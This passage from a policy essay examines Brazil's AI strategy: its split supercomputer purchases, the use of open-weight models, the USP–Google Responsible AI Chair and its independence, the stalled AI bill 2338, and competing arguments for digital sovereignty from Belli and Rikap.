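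A second project, in Rio de Janeiro, will cost R$1.3 billion and involve the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. The science minister said the government had rewritten the PBIA to buy one American and one Chinese supercomputer, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil to order two supercomputers, one from each superpower*. This is a sensible hedge, since neither country could then cut off both machines. But Brazil will have to maintain two foreign systems, and programs written for one may need a lot of work before they run well on the other.

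### Models that anyone can download

In the *Revista USP* introduction, Arbix described two conflicting trends, with no resolution in sight. Some developers were spending billions of dollars on ever larger models that most countries and small companies could not match. Others were working on smaller, open-source systems to try to catch up with the leaders.

Both trends have continued, but open models are no longer as reliably small as he suggested. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones, and many of them are very large. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so a hospital can download it for free but be unable to afford the computers to run it well. FACC's buyers require suppliers to test their machines on a set of models including R1 and the largest Llama 3.1. These tests are standard in the industry, so they aren't evidence of which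 models Brazil will use.

Small models have meanwhile become much better. A Brazilian university with a single server can now run models that outperform any available when the op-ed came out. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the same held for hospital paperwork, a task that costs R$100,000 this year would cost about R$7,700 next year and R$600 the year after. The real savings would probably be smaller, because hospital paperwork is less tidy than benchmark tasks.

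This helps countries behind the frontier by weakening one of the threats of technological dependence. A supplier that doubles its price is much less of a threat if a competitor will soon offer the same quality for a fraction of that price, provided the hospital can switch. But the figure is the cost of matching an old result. Reaching the frontier is still extremely expensive, so cheaper AI helps Brazil become a good user more than it helps it become a leading producer.

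A downloaded model would free the hospital in Recife from the risk of being cut off and from paying in dollars for each query. The hospital's engineers could also train the model further on Brazilian medical records. That would build the kind of skill Arbix wants and give the public databases a practical use long before Brazil could train a large model of its own.

The hospital would still depend partly on the model's developer, as well as on imported chips. Developers of open-weight models rarely publish all their training data, so the hospital's engineers could test the model but could not fully check what it had learned. They might find, for example, that it answered questions about medicines sold in China or the United States far better than questions about those that SUS provides. Some licences also restrict what users may do with a model.

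The hospital would depend on the developer for the next version too. DeepSeek or any other company could stop publishing its models, or its government could forbid it to. The copy in Recife would keep working, but within a year or two it would probably be far behind the models that hospitals elsewhere were renting.

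## Working with Google: the 2025 proposal and the case for digital sovereignty

When a country will rely on foreign AI developers for years, Arbix prefers working closely with them and trying to learn from them to keeping them at a distance. On 2 December 2025 USP and Google launched the Responsible AI Chair at the university's Institute of Advanced Studies. The chair is a programme of research, training and public debate led by Carlos Américo Pacheco, an economist who ran the research foundation FAPESP for nine years.

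### Why the university went to Google

In his speech at the launch, Arbix argued that no country can do without AI and that Brazil, which has trouble mastering it, must learn, absorb and develop it quickly. He said USP could help by greatly expanding AI research, encouraging young students and training professionals. "That is why we went to Google," he told the audience, calling the company a world leader in AI that was open to dialogue and was investing more in Brazil. The *Valor* op-ed of the same day helps explain the urgency, since he and his co-authors warned there that Brazil's opportunities would not last.

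Arbix said the chair's members can't design new algorithms but can find people who can. They have experience in public policy and in running science agencies, and they want to work on regulation, the labour market and the safety of AI systems. He expected differences with Google, which he described as a different kind of institution from a university, and hoped to overcome them through constant dialogue and mutual respect.

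The argument is that Brazil urgently needs to learn to develop AI, but the chair's subjects are rules, jobs and safety. A sociologist's research on how chatbots change call-centre work is useful, but it brings Brazil no closer to building a chatbot. The argument also shows only that Brazil needs a capable partner, which might be IBM or a Chinese laboratory. The most likely reason for choosing Google is that the company was willing and already planned an engineering office on the USP campus.

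### What the op-ed asks for

Arbix wrote the op-ed with Pacheco and Alexandre Freire, who works on privacy, security and user protection at Google. According to a note in the text, *Valor*, which published it, would have a seat on the chair's council. The newspaper, which covers Google, would therefore help guide a programme that Google supports. *Valor*'s presence might make the chair more open, but its reporters would be in an awkward position if they had to cover the chair.

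Pacheco and colleagues wanted Brazil to learn from both rich countries and simpler, more efficient uses of AI elsewhere. They mentioned farms in Kenya, online education platforms in India and the detection of fake medicines in Nigeria, but named no particular project. One company working in Nigeria, RxAll, makes a handheld scanner that shines light on a pill and compares the result with a database of genuine medicines.

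This is one of the few places where Arbix, or a text he signed, presents other countries of the Global South as worth imitating in AI. The examples also soften his old complaint about Brazilian companies that settle for being users. All three are applications, and a country can build good applications on models and chips that others make. If success means building applications like these, Brazil needs far less computing power than it would to compete with the leading laboratories, but it would still depend on the companies that make the models and chips.

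The op-ed calls for a leap in digital infrastructure and training, and for a new mentality based on cooperation and experimentation. Its example of experimentation is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company tests a product under relaxed rules. A health regulator might let a start-up try an AI triage tool in three clinics for a year, with a doctor checking every decision, before setting rules for everyone else. The regulator would learn how the tool fails while exposing few patients to it. The risk is that the company also teaches the regulator to see the problem as the company does, and large companies have the most staff to spare for that.

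Pacheco and colleagues also mentioned Bill 2338 of 2023, Brazil's proposed AI law, and said the debate on it was well under way. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after senators had proposed almost 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The bill sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets different rules for each level.

The bill then slowed down. It reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). A special committee held 12 public hearings on it between May and September, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) summarised. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that he wanted to talk to the Senate first. That was a sensible precaution, because a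 bill that the Chamber changes has to go back to the Senate.

By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported in late August that the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still the bill's rapporteur. The chair therefore had at least its first eight months to inform the debate.

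Google has a large stake in that debate. In May 2023, when the Chamber was about to vote on a different bill, on online disinformation, Google put a link on its Brazilian home page to a text opposing it. The government ordered the company to label the text as advertising, Google took the link down, and the Chamber postponed the vote. Regulation is also one of the chair's main subjects, though Google's campaign against the bill does not mean that it will interfere with the chair.

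### Money, independence and the first year

Google announced its plans for the chair in June 2025. Coelho (2025), the company's head in Brazil, wrote in *What we announced at Google for Brazil 2025* that the chair would expand research on responsible AI. He did not name a sum, a duration or any rules to protect the researchers' independence, and neither did Arbix and his co-authors in December.

Other partnerships have disclosed more about their funding. The day after the USP launch, University of Toronto's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported a Google contribution of 10 million dollars to an AI chair there. The funding for USP's own AI centre, where Arbix works, was also public from the start. FAPESP and IBM would each pay R$2 million a year for five years, or R$20 million in total, according to Alisson (2020) in *Center for Artificial Intelligence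 supported by FAPESP, IBM and USP starts operating*. Five years later, after a public call for proposals, the telecoms company Claro and FAPESP chose USP for a centre on 5G and generative AI. Its budget was more than R$40 million, according to Agência FAPESP's *New Applied Research Center will invest more than BRL 40 million* (2025).

FAPESP's role in those two centres matters as much as the figures, because a public funder has its own rules and can keep some of the work going if the company loses interest.

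A researcher at the chair might find that Google's model gives worse medical advice to people who write the Portuguese of the rural north-east. Google might want to fix the problem before anyone publishes, which could be reasonable for a month but not for a year. Somebody has to decide how long to wait, and mutual respect won't help much if the two sides disagree. A contract that guaranteed the right to publish, left appointments to USP and fixed the funding for several years would solve most of these problems. The chair may well have such a contract, but outsiders need to see the terms before they can rely on the chair's findings about Google.

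In June 2026 the chair advertised a postdoctoral fellowship. Five people applied, and the institute ranked three of them, according to IEA-USP (2026). This is a normal start for a new chair, but it is much smaller than the mass expansion of AI research that Arbix described at the launch.

Google's engineering office in São Paulo could do more for technical skill. In *Renewing our commitment to Brazil*, Coelho (2022) promised a centre for up to 400 staff on the USP campus by the end of 2024, at first for engineers working on privacy, security and safety, which is Freire's field. By December 2025 the opening had slipped to 2026. When it held its annual Brazilian event in June, Google (2026) wrote of "expanding our engineering footprint" but did not announce that the office had opened.

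### The case for digital sovereignty

Supporters of digital sovereignty start from much the same facts as Arbix but worry more about who is in control. Luca Belli, a law professor at the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV) in Rio de Janeiro and an editor of the 2025 book on sovereignty and AI, made this case in a 2023 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He wants Brazil to be able to understand, develop and control AI systems. He argues that this requires computing power, reliable electricity, decent internet access, cybersecurity, good rules for data and algorithms, and a population with digital skills.

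Arbix has asked for most of the things on that list, including computers, trained people and better use of public data. Belli's point about internet access is less familiar. Many Brazilian phone plans let customers use a few apps, such as WhatsApp, without using up their data allowance. People with little money therefore spend most of their time online in those apps, and the companies that own them collect the data that a Brazilian competitor would need. This advantage comes partly from how internet access is sold in Brazil, so a regulator could reduce it without buying chips.

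Belli has also pointed to Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in 2020, as a good example of sovereignty. The central bank runs the system and sets its rules, and private companies, including Google, compete to offer services on it. Coelho reported that Google had added Pix to Google Pay and was bringing it to its Chrome browser. In this case a foreign company adapted to a Brazilian public system because its customers already used it, nearly the reverse of the case of the hospital in Recife.

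Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, wants to go further. In *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024), she and four colleagues proposed a public-led "digital stack", the layers of technology that a digital service needs, from data centres to models and platforms. International consortia would provide the computing infrastructure, and new public institutions, with civil society represented, would govern basic services such as search engines and large AI models. Governments would create demand by moving their contracts away from the big technology companies. The proposal also includes safeguards against state surveillance, since a government that ran the whole stack could use it to watch its citizens.

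Rikap and Arbix both think a few companies have too much power over AI, and both want a larger public role in research. But Rikap wants governments to stop awarding these companies contracts, while Arbix wants a public university to work with one of them.

Rikap's earlier research gives a reason for caution. In an article on big technology companies and development, she and the economist Bengt-Åke Lundvall found that these companies write papers with many universities but rarely share the resulting patents, so the companies keep most of the knowledge they can sell. This concern applies more to Google's engineering office, where the company would presumably own whatever the engineers build, than to the chair, which designs no algorithms and so will have few patents to lose.

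### Do the skills stay in Brazil?

Brazil has been through something similar. In 2005 Google bought Akwan, a search company founded by professors at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, and made it the basis of an engineering centre in Belo Horizonte. The engineers could work on products used worldwide without emigrating, which kept their skills in Brazil and available to other employers. One of Akwan's founders, Nivio Ziviani, later started an AI company of his own. But Akwan's search engine for the Brazilian web disappeared, and Google owns the centre's work, so Brazil did not keep control of the technology.

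That is a fairly good result by the standards of Arbix, who mostly cares about skill, but a poor one by those of Belli or Rikap. An office with 400 well-paid engineers would also draw some of them from universities and Brazilian companies that can't match Google's salaries. The effect depends on how many of these engineers would otherwise have left the country.

Training programmes vary even more. Coelho announced in 2025 that Google would train a million Brazilians in AI and cloud computing, with 300 universities as partners, and that students could use a premium version of Gemini, Google's AI model, for free until the end of 2026. A year later Google tripled the target to three million people and joined a scheme to train over a million small businesses in its own AI tools. A student who learns how to test a model for bias can later apply that skill to a Chinese model, but much of what a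 shopkeeper learns about operating Gemini will be useful only while she keeps using it.

The free subscription is the clearest example of a supplier getting people into the habit of using its product. It also benefits poor students by giving them a tool that rich students already pay for. Switching chatbots is still easy for one person, but much harder for an organisation like the hospital in Recife.

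Google Cloud's partnership with Serpro, the federal government's IT company, improves sovereignty over data but does little for sovereignty over software. In September 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced the partnership and the launch of Gemini on a system that customers keep in their own data centres. One version works with no connection to outside networks. A hospital using that version could keep its patients' records in the building and would be harder to cut off, but it would still need Google for any change to the model.

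Google's open-weight models offer more. In the 2025 announcement, Coelho also promised a model for Portuguese built on Gemma 3, which anyone can download. A Brazilian team could adapt it and keep its version even if Google left the country. If the chair wanted to build skills that outlast the partnership, it would do better to teach students to examine how such a model works internally than to use one through a paid service.

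USP also has partners other than Google. It was the first Latin American member of the AI Alliance, a network of more than 100 organisations that promotes open development, according to Jornal da USP's *USP joins collaborative network to develop artificial intelligence based on open innovation* (2024). Having several partners makes it easier for a university to manage if it loses one. The AI Alliance is subject to some corporate influence, since IBM and Meta founded it, but members that leave can keep using the open software they have learned.

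### Can Brazil afford its own stack?

Brazil can afford parts of its own digital infrastructure. A factory for the most advanced chips costs 20 billion dollars or more, over four times the whole budget of the federal AI plan, so Brazil will be importing chips for a long time. It can afford data centres. Coelho put Google's investment in its Brazilian infrastructure between 2017 and mid-2022 at over R$1.6 billion, and the government has set aside a little over R$1 billion for its supercomputer near Natal. But Google plans to double its cloud infrastructure in Brazil by 2030, according to Souza's *Google Cloud planeja dobrar infraestrutura no Brasil até 2030* (2026). A public cloud would have to compete with that or rely on government contracts, as Rikap suggests.

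Models look the most affordable. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about 5.6 million dollars, or roughly R$34 million at the exchange rate of the time, which is less than the budget of Claro's centre at USP. That figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and chips, which together cost far more than the final run. Brazil could pay for one such model quite easily, but keeping a team together for ten years and paying for a new model every few months would be much harder. Even a free public model will lose its users to Gemini if it falls two years behind.

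This favours selective sovereignty. Brazil could run its own cloud for sensitive records, adapt open-weight models and write public rules that private companies must follow, as it did with Pix. It would buy the rest from several suppliers. Rikap's international consortia could spread the cost of larger models, although governments with different languages, budgets and electoral calendars would have to agree on what to build.

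Brazil can still work with Google, but it should now probably ask for open models and published terms in return, and for students to be able to use a competitor's system as well as they use Google's.

### The 2024 warning and the 2025 partnership

In 2024 Arbix wrote that a few AI companies were stronger than most countries and held back attempts to regulate them. The next year he appeared alongside one of those companies and praised its openness. Neither the list of risks in his speech nor the op-ed mentioned the concentration of corporate power. Pacheco and colleagues require responsible AI to be safe, protect privacy, reduce risks and guard against misuse, conditions that a monopoly could meet.

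A critic would conclude that the partnership has already narrowed what Arbix talks about. Google didn't have to censor anything, because people rarely criticise a sponsor at the launch of a programme it supports, and a senior Google employee was unlikely to sign an article about Google's excessive power. The omission matters more in a programme about responsible AI than it would in one about weather forecasting, because who can be held responsible for AI depends largely on who controls it.

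On a charitable reading, Arbix went to Google because of his 2024 warning. If companies know far more about AI than governments do, a country that wants to regulate them needs people who understand how they work, and it will find few such people without working with the companies. In 2021 he had already argued that Brazil would be stuck with outdated technology unless it engaged with the leading economies. When he wrote the warning, he worked at a centre part-funded by IBM, so he evidently thought he could criticise corporate power while working with a corporation. His remedy in 2024 was a national ecosystem with trained professionals and its own rules, and the op-ed says the chair can help form an AI ecosystem.

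The charitable reading explains more of his record, and a short speech at a ceremony is weak evidence that he has changed his mind. But that reading holds only if the chair's researchers are free to use what they learn against Google's interests. The AI bill could be an early test. If the researchers concluded that Brazil needed a rule that Google opposed, they would have to say so publicly while Congress could still act on it.
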